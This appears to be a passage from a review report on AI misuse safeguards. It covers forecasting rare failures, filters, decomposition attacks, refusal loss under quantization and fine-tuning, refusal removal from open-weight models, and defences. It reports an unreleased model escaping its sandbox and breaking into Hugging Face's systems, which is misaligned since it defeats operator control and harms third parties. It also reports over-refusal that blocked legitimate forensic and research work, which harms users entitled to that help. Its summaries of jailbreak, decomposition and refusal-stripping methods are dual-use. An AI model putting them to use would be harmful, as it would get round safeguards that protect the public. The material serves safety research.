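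### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to contain

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such failures from a small test. A single answer is either harmful or not, but the probability of a harmful answer also shows how close a request came to causing a failure. The method has six steps:

1. Collect test requests that resemble the ones the model will receive in use.
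2. For each request, estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer, by sampling many answers or by computing how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which puts probabilities of very different sizes on a manageable scale.
4. Keep the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 requests, the top score stands for about one request in 1,000, the second for one in 500, and so on.
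5. Fit a straight line through these ten points, log S = aψ + b. S is the share of requests that score above ψ, and a and b are the constants that fit best.
6. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in use. The highest score should then be about ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which corresponds to a probability of p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the line puts the chance of a harmful answer at one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the worst request in 100, and at one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests, so the worst request in 100,000 would have an exponent of about 1.8, or a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer.

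The researchers can also forecast the risk from all requests together:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts, except that each request has its own probability. The result can be high even if no single request is likely to fail.

The method makes two assumptions about the extreme tail, the tiny share of requests with the highest scores. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the ten points used to fit it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect this, but not for every distribution. The second is that the test includes the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures in deployment.

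Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

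Most of these forecasts concerned the usually tiny chance that the model would write one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key term, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. The test and deployment requests also came from the same source, so the results don't cover attackers who change their approach.

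Estimating small probabilities takes many samples, but later work has reduced the number needed. Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the model that they had altered to refuse less, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from brute-force sampling, but altering the model requires access to its parameters.

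Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasts on real user messages marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. A forecast can be too low because the test happens to lack a rare type of request. In another of their experiments, especially effective attack prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, and a line fitted to the other prompts can't predict their effect. The 891 prompts that stood in for deployment usually contained at least one.

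Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line. In a game where a small model guards a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids straight-line extrapolation by dividing a rare event into stages of increasing severity. If one prompt in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the prompts at each stage reaches the next, then one in 10,000 reaches the fourth. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the paper applies it to excessively long and repetitive answers, not dangerous ones. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't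 predict how often a failure will happen in use.

### Half a million flags a day

A filter's false alarms also grow with traffic. Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its filter flags 0.05% of all exchanges, including 90 of the dangerous ones. Anthropic measured that 0.05% flag rate for its newest published filters, and the other numbers are invented.

- Flags: 1,000,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500,000
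- Dangerous exchanges among them: 90
- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: 90 ÷ 500,000 = 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600

The flag still raises the chance that an exchange is dangerous from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5,600, an 1,800-fold increase. That may justify withholding one answer, but it is very weak evidence against the person who asked.

Reviewing every flag by hand would be hard to sustain. At two minutes each, 500,000 flags a day would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. Each reviewer would see a dangerous exchange about once every 23 working days.

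A second automatic check can make reviewers' work manageable. If it kept 90% of the dangerous exchanges and cleared 99.9% of the harmless ones, reviewers would receive about 580 cases a day, of which 81 would be dangerous. But the second check would have to clear nearly all the harmless exchanges that the first wrongly flagged, which is difficult if both respond to the same alarming words.

Banning accounts automatically is riskier because false flags add up over time. If each harmless exchange has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, someone who has 20 a day, or 600 a month, has a 26% chance of at least one flag in a month. Requiring three flags before a ban reduces the monthly risk to about 0.4%. But some users get more false flags than others. A biologist whose harmless questions trigger the filter 1% of the time would have a 94% chance of reaching three flags in a month. A rule that counts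 flags can therefore rarely ban ordinary users but still ban most researchers who work near a forbidden topic.

Companies already ban accounts on a large scale. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals cover every kind of policy violation, including use from unsupported regions, so most of the bans may be unrelated to filters for dangerous content.

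In the second half of 2025, banned users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. This doesn't establish how many bans were mistaken. The number of appeals was less than 4% of the number of bans, and some wrongly banned users may have left without appealing. Users who knew they had broken the rules may also have appealed.

### Harm split across exchanges

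In the arithmetic so far, each exchange is either dangerous or harmless. But someone can divide a harmful project into individually harmless questions and spread them over several sessions, accounts or companies' models. A better filter for single exchanges can't solve this problem, because other people ask the same questions for legitimate reasons.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting a harmful question into parts helps an attacker in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wrote 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that safety-trained models usually refuse. Asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and answered only 1.3% correctly. When a weaker open-weight model split each question into parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the score rose to between 45% and 51%. Guessing accounts for some of the correct answers,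 but the weaker model on its own did little better than chance. GPT-5 is now several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

Using two models also limits what any company can detect. GPT-5's operator could see the smaller questions, but the final answer was produced on a computer it didn't control.

A monitor is more likely to detect misuse if it can consider a person's requests together. Brown and colleagues gave a language model the most suspicious requests from each simulated user's history. Given one harmful and one harmless user, it would rank the harmful one as more suspicious 86% of the time. When it judged requests one at a time, it ranked the harmful case higher 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But false alarms rose sharply when a user's harmless requests greatly outnumbered the harmful ones, even with the full history.

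This kind of monitor also depends on knowing which requests belong together. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that splitting a project across sessions removes the shared history these monitors rely on. *TwinGate* (2026) tries to reconnect related requests in anonymous traffic, and reports better results than earlier defences. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when a service could not link an attacker's accounts, each of the ten monitoring policies they tested either missed attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. They recommend additional protections such as reliable identity checks.

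### What operators learn from traffic

Heavy traffic also gives operators more examples of rare attacks to learn from. If one exchange in 10 million uses a particular jailbreak, a service with a billion exchanges a day receives about 100 examples daily, while one with 100,000 exchanges a day receives about one every 100 days.

A few examples of attacks can be enough to improve a defence. In an early experiment, *Rapid Response* (2024) tested several defences after giving each one example of every jailbreak strategy. The two that improved fastest, one of which retrained a filter, cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests generally rose as the defences adapted, so operators that patch quickly also need to check whether each patch blocks harmless requests. The AI Security Institute has since listed faster fixes as one reason its experts need longer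 to break leading systems.

It is hard to test how much fast patching hinders a real attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches new attacks every 24 hours. A red-teamer who finds a jailbreak could get through a prepared list of requests before the next patch, while a real attacker might need only a few answers that day and spend the rest of it on other parts of the project. The proposed test therefore applies a patch after 24 hours or after the red-teamer has received as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day, whichever comes first.

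Past traffic can also reveal problems before a new model is released. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour across several GPT-5 models. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by around a factor of ten. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half in the GPT-5.4 study, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. Outside testers can try the same method on public conversations, but OpenAI's average error was larger with those (a factor of 2.44) than with its own recent traffic (1.75).

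Learning from traffic works best for failures that are common or easy to recognise. A jailbreak that thousands of people copy leaves many similar prompts, and half a million flags a day include plenty of harmless exchanges that can be used to reduce false alarms. Dangerous exchanges that pass the filter unflagged are much harder to find. In the earlier example there are 10 a day among a billion exchanges, so a team that reviewed a million randomly chosen exchanges every day would expect to find one about every 100 days.

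## Do refusals survive compression, fine-tuning and open release?

Operators often run a modified version of the model its developer tested. They compress it to save memory and computation, fine-tune it for a task, or start from a copy someone else has altered. All of these changes affect parameters that also produce refusals, but operators often check only whether the model still performs its task well.

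### Storing parameters at lower precision

Developers usually train and test a model with each parameter stored in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the parameters to fewer bits. At 4 bits, each parameter can take only 16 values, and the model shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*).

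*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized copies of six small models with the most precise available version of each model. Some copies used GGUF, a family of formats common on personal computers. Others used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values.

| Format | Largest change in refusal rate, in percentage points | Copies that lost at least 10 points with answer quality nearly intact |
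|---|---:|---:|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 2.6 | 0 of 4 |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 1.8 | 0 of 6 |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 8.2 | 1 of 6 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 16.4 | 2 of 6 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 56.8 | 3 of 5 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 51.4 | 4 of 6 |

The two columns measure refusal differently, so a 3-bit copy appears in the last column even though the largest change in the first column is 8.2 points.

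In GGUF copies, the damage appeared at 3 bits and below. But seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies lost 12 to 68 points at 4 bits while still answering ordinary questions well. The GPTQ copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B lost the most, even though its ordinary answers matched reference answers more closely than the original's. An operator who tested safety only when quality had dropped would have approved this copy.

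Kaya investigated why copies with the same number of bits behave so differently. Rounding changes the original parameters, W, by an error, E. To separate the size of the error from its pattern, Kaya built models with the parameters

W + a × E

Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit copy, while ½ halves its error, 2 doubles it, and −1 reverses it. Kaya also built copies with errors of the same size that were shuffled or random.

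The three models in the study, with three to four billion parameters each, reacted differently to 4-bit rounding:

- Llama 3.2 3B became stricter. It complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.
- Qwen2.5 3B became weaker, but only when the researcher supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. It then continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Human labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error.
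- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change.

Shuffled and random errors moved refusal rates in both directions, with an average change close to zero. The effect of the real rounding error grew roughly in proportion to its scaling factor, a, and the estimated effect changed sign when the error was reversed. The pattern of the rounding errors therefore matters as well as their size. Even half the real error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, though it barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text.

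This may explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate 22.7 points lower than the original's, while Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change. The two studies used different prompts and different copies, so the comparison is rough.

None of Kaya's 8-bit copies had a significantly different refusal rate after correction for multiple tests. The verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions, so an operator who retries only a few prompts could easily mistake this instability for damage, or miss real damage. Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantized, according to earlier work that Kaya reviews, and testing only the original wouldn't reveal the problem.

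Neither study included a model with more than about seven billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how quantization affects large commercial models.

### Removing parameters and copying answers

Pruning makes a model cheaper to run by removing parameters that seem to contribute little. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) removed half the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B. With one common pruning method, the model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Across pruning, quantization and distillation, they found that a model could become less safe even when it kept its performance.

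The effect of pruning on refusals depends on which parameters it removes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) pruned three models by 30% and reports refusal rates up to 50% higher when the method protected components important to safety. Pruning can also strengthen refusals. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning that targeted unsafe behaviour raised the refusal rate on one test set from 55.7% to 93.2%.

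In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student can copy a refusal without learning the reasoning that led to it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested whether using OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher would make students more resistant to jailbreaks in several languages. Jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher only 3.1% of the time, but its weaknesses were worse in the students.

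Other effects are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a student model distilled from a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model. The student refused 32% of harmless prompts about moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the chat model. But in one privacy test, the student leaked information 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the chat model.

A distilled model's refusals can also be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 largely settled whether to refuse in its opening sentence, while in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the decision developed gradually during reasoning. Distillation may have trained the smaller model only to imitate deliberation.

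### Fine-tuning for ordinary purposes

Businesses fine-tune models to write in a house style, handle a specialised subject or follow a fixed format. In 2023, a team led by Xiangyu Qi showed that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless data, could weaken its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews this and other early work, including a study in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its provider's fine-tuning service.

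In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers looked for the cause of the safety loss by fine-tuning models on answers the models had written themselves. This kept the training process but removed most of the new content. Safety improved slightly at first and eventually fell a little below its starting level, a much smaller drop than with new data. The content or format of the data therefore seems to matter more than the mechanics of training.

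*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scores models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that comply and are specific and convincing. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. The researchers tried many training settings and reported the most harmful result that left the model's general ability mostly intact, so an ordinary fine-tuning project would probably weaken refusals less.

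Narrow training can also cause misbehaviour that has little to do with refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave answers that were hostile to people or otherwise misaligned about 20% of the time on a set of unrelated questions. It still refused harmful requests far more often than a model trained to comply with them, so a refusal test alone could miss the problem.

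Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can inspect the training data. In July 2025, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service screened for harmful fine-tuning but Google's Vertex AI did not, according to *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025). These practices may have changed since. But researchers have disguised harmful training data well enough to pass screening, as Hossain and colleagues note. A company that runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers can still filter what customers send and receive.

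Operators can sometimes restore lost refusals with little computing power, though this helps only if they want the model to refuse. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a way to do it while quantizing a fine-tuned model. For a model with seven billion parameters, this took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### What happens after an open release

Filters and account bans don't apply to downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's response to a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone, which it couldn't do for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

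A model's trained refusals are copied along with its parameters, but removing them is cheap. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B for less than $200 in computing. Casper and colleagues suggest that even an attack requiring thousands of training steps (updates to the parameters) may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already circulating.

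Removing refusals doesn't have to reduce a model's abilities much either. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five with extra defences. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning by 10% or less, in relative terms. Within that limit, the most damaging attack on each model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Larger models were no harder to alter, with Llama 3 70B reaching 0.93 and Qwen3 32B reaching 0.88.

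The limit on lost ability matters because an altered model can stop refusing but be too impaired to give useful answers. When the researchers removed the limit, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's test score from 59% to 18%. Reasoning models may lose more ability than ordinary chat models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removing a reasoning model's refusal signal increased harmful answers but also noticeably reduced general ability.

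People who want a model without refusals no longer need to alter one themselves. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026, and by early September a startup was offering a version with the refusals removed. The startup says this version kept its reasoning, programming and agent abilities, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The startup markets the model for offensive cybersecurity and red-teaming, and still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. The US government's voluntary pre-release safety checks don't cover open-source models.

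How dangerous this is depends on the model's abilities. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. OpenAI's result can't be assumed to hold for later, more capable models such as GLM-5.3.

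### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make refusals survive changes to a model's parameters. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe and test two such methods in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

The first, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), rehearses attacks during training. It repeats four steps:

1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples for several steps.
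2. Measure how strongly the attacked version prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. Adjust the original parameters so that the attacked version would prefer refusals.
4. Penalise changes in how the original model handles harmless text.

The training minimises

L(θ) = average of H(attack(θ)) + λ × R(θ)

- θ is the model's parameters, and attack(θ) is the parameters after a simulated attack.
- H is the preference for harmful answers after the attack, averaged over the simulated attacks.
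- R is the damage to ordinary behaviour. It includes errors in predicting harmless text and changes in the model's internal activity.
- λ sets how much weight to give ordinary behaviour.

The second method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Each kind of training pushes the parameters in some direction, called a gradient. SEAM measures how closely the gradient for learning harmful answers, gₕ, matches the one for learning ordinary answers, gₒ:

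S = (gₕ · gₒ) ÷ (|gₕ| × |gₒ|)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the bars mean the length of each gradient. S is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. SEAM pushes S towards −1, so that each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. It also trains the model to refuse and to assign a low probability to harmful answers.

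Both methods assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. But a model has usually learned the harmful information in pretraining, so an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing. Kuo and colleagues tried two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning, separately and together, on versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered before and after the more effective choice of attack:

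| Test set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 86% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 28% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 99% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 98% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 38% |

These figures count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of an attack worked. Ten variants chosen in advance achieved, on average, 85% of the stronger attack's full success rate, so the extensive search wasn't essential. Adding this kind of attack to the training reduced success rates by only 10% to 20%.

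TAR held up much better than SEAM, but it can seriously damage the model. Hossain and colleagues tested a published TAR version of Llama 3 8B and found that it scored about 18% on the general test, down from 45%. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers that weren't in the required format. The worst harmfulness score after an attack fell by only 0.12.

They also applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness after deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' general test scores to between 7% and 9% without preventing the attacks. Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. One of them, Booster, reduced Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 with carefully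 chosen settings. Such defences may protect against accidental damage even though they don't stop a determined attacker.

Defences commonly hold up much better against weak attacks than strong ones. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Casper and colleagues found that the best results in other researchers' tests were only several hundred steps.

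Refusals are easy to remove because they depend on a few parts of the model, and a newer approach tries to stop that dependence. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) reports that fine-tuning four models this way made some attacks succeed up to 90% less often and largely preserved general abilities. Given how earlier defences fared, other researchers need to test this result with attacks adapted to the method.

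### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals can't make it reveal something it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

They built a two-stage filter for the training data, which works like the cascades that check live traffic:

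1. A list of technical terms, drawn from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, checks every document. A document that contains fewer than two terms stays in, and more than 90% of documents pass this way.
2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those it considers dangerous.

This filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For their strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged. That removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the final phase, many of them harmless.

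The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology, and sometimes did no better than guessing. Their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the kind of text they had filtered out, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still knew less about dangerous biology than the unfiltered model, and they resisted at least ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier defences.

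One of those earlier defences was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful topics while leaving it unchanged on harmless ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid this defence but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

Resisting 10,000 training steps is a strong result, but an attack of that length is not expensive. Each one took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 chip-hours, and an attacker could train for longer. The attacker would also need suitable text, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier that is.

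A prompt or search tool can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models a research abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models then answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

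This limit may matter less when the information is easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model. But finding and understanding the right source takes expertise, which a model might provide. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, so a model that never learned the subject might also search badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that tested this directly in large models.

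Attempts to go further than filtering have had little success. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false information about dangerous biology, expecting this to make the true facts harder to recover. The training had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that even false biology text helped the models guess the answers.

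Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation was ineffective when OpenAI researchers applied it to gpt-oss. It is hard to tell why, because developers publish so little about what they filter. Across studies, filtering worked best when it removed whole areas of science, and less well with narrow scientific topics and general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply.

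Filtering training data may be especially difficult for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may also work out dangerous information by combining harmless facts from its training data. A larger model might do this more easily. O'Brien and colleagues tested only 6.9-billion-parameter models, mainly on factual questions, so their results don't establish how well filtering would keep a frontier model from helping with a real project.

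A closed model's ability to use supplied information could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous biology out of its model and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. After an open release, the developer can't control what anyone connects to the model.

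## Do companies loosen safeguards under cost and competitive pressure?

People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals themselves. With a closed model, only the operator can loosen the safeguards, and it has commercial reasons to do so. Filters use computing power and can delay answers, and customers whose harmless requests get blocked may leave for a rival with looser rules.

A company loses money when it blocks a paying customer's harmless request, but most of the damage from a harmful answer falls on other people. Suppose a looser filter would let through 1,000 more harmless requests, worth $1 each to the company, and one more harmful request. Loosening the filter makes financial sense for the company if it expects to lose less than $1,000 from the harmful answer through lawsuits, fines and damage to its reputation, even if the victims lose far more.

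### Customers who can't wait

Security teams have some of the strongest complaints about blocking. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, described a "safety penalty" for defenders when a model refuses to decipher disguised malware or explain a working exploit. The analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack.

Talos's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, which refused the forensic request. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, and the switch delayed their response.

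Talos suggests several ways for security teams to avoid such refusals. They can run a model on their own hardware or rent computing from a provider that adds no refusals. They can also keep using a cloud model and automatically send whatever it refuses to a less restricted model they control. Talos argues that these options have become more attractive because open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that used to make the restrictions worth tolerating.

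This is good evidence of a complaint about refusals, but it doesn't show that providers are losing many customers. Talos doesn't report how often cloud models refuse security work or how many teams have switched, and it advises organisations to start by measuring their own refusal rates. Operators can also respond without loosening safeguards for everyone. For example, OpenAI's trusted access settings let vetted defenders do work that GPT-6 Astra would otherwise refuse.

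### How much strictness varies

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found very large differences in how often models refuse. If competition forced every company towards the same rules, these rates would be similar. They gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein research, arranged in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set described the same task but used different proteins: a human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism under especially tight controls. Each model received every prompt five times in May 2026, and other AI models classified the answers.

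The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Any well-trained model should refuse these. The table gives refusal rates for nine of the models:

| Model | Human proteins | Toxins and tightly controlled organisms | All 141 research prompts | Openly harmful prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
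| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

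A company's country explained little of this variation. Kimi and DeepSeek are both Chinese but are near opposite ends of the range. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models in how often they refused prompts about human proteins. But the panel was small and included only one European model, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

The company that made the model mattered more, mainly because of Anthropic. After accounting for the task and the level of risk, the odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 78. The researchers found no significant difference among the remaining companies.

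Most of Anthropic's strictness probably comes from a filter. When its models refused the openly harmful prompts, the refusal was always a content block instead of a written answer. On the research prompts, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, which suggests a few standard messages rather than case-by-case reasoning. The company could therefore change these refusal rates quickly.

A high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model is good at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. To measure that, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J:

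J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. With the toxin and controlled-organism prompts counted as dangerous, Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787 (0.817 − 0.030). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.234 and Kimi scored 0.038.

These scores depend heavily on which prompts count as dangerous. The toxin prompts describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin might help neutralise it, so refusing isn't always right. When only the 15 openly harmful prompts count as dangerous, Gemini's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922.

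The prompts were also undisguised, so RefusalBench doesn't measure whether Anthropic's safety margin helps against jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's tests, Claude Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and harmful prompts. How often a model refused harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how often it gave harmful answers. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one test set and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 0.8% and 0.2%.

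A company with badly calibrated safeguards can therefore annoy fewer customers without accepting more harm. Once the safeguards are well calibrated, refusing fewer harmless requests means allowing more harmful ones. The study covered only plain English prompts and models without filters, so it can't show how close commercial systems are to good calibration.

### Rivals as a stated reason

Companies rarely announce that they have loosened a filter to save money or keep customers, but they do publish changes to their safety policies, and two of those changes mention other developers.

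In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how it manages severe risks, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause allowing adjustments drew criticism.

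As FAR.AI has argued, safeguards prevent less harm when a rival already offers the same dangerous help. But that is also when customers can most easily switch to the rival, so OpenAI's clause would allow looser rules just as commercial pressure increased. The clause makes competition an explicit possible reason for loosening safeguards, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has loosened any. OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity safeguards have become stricter since it adopted the clause.

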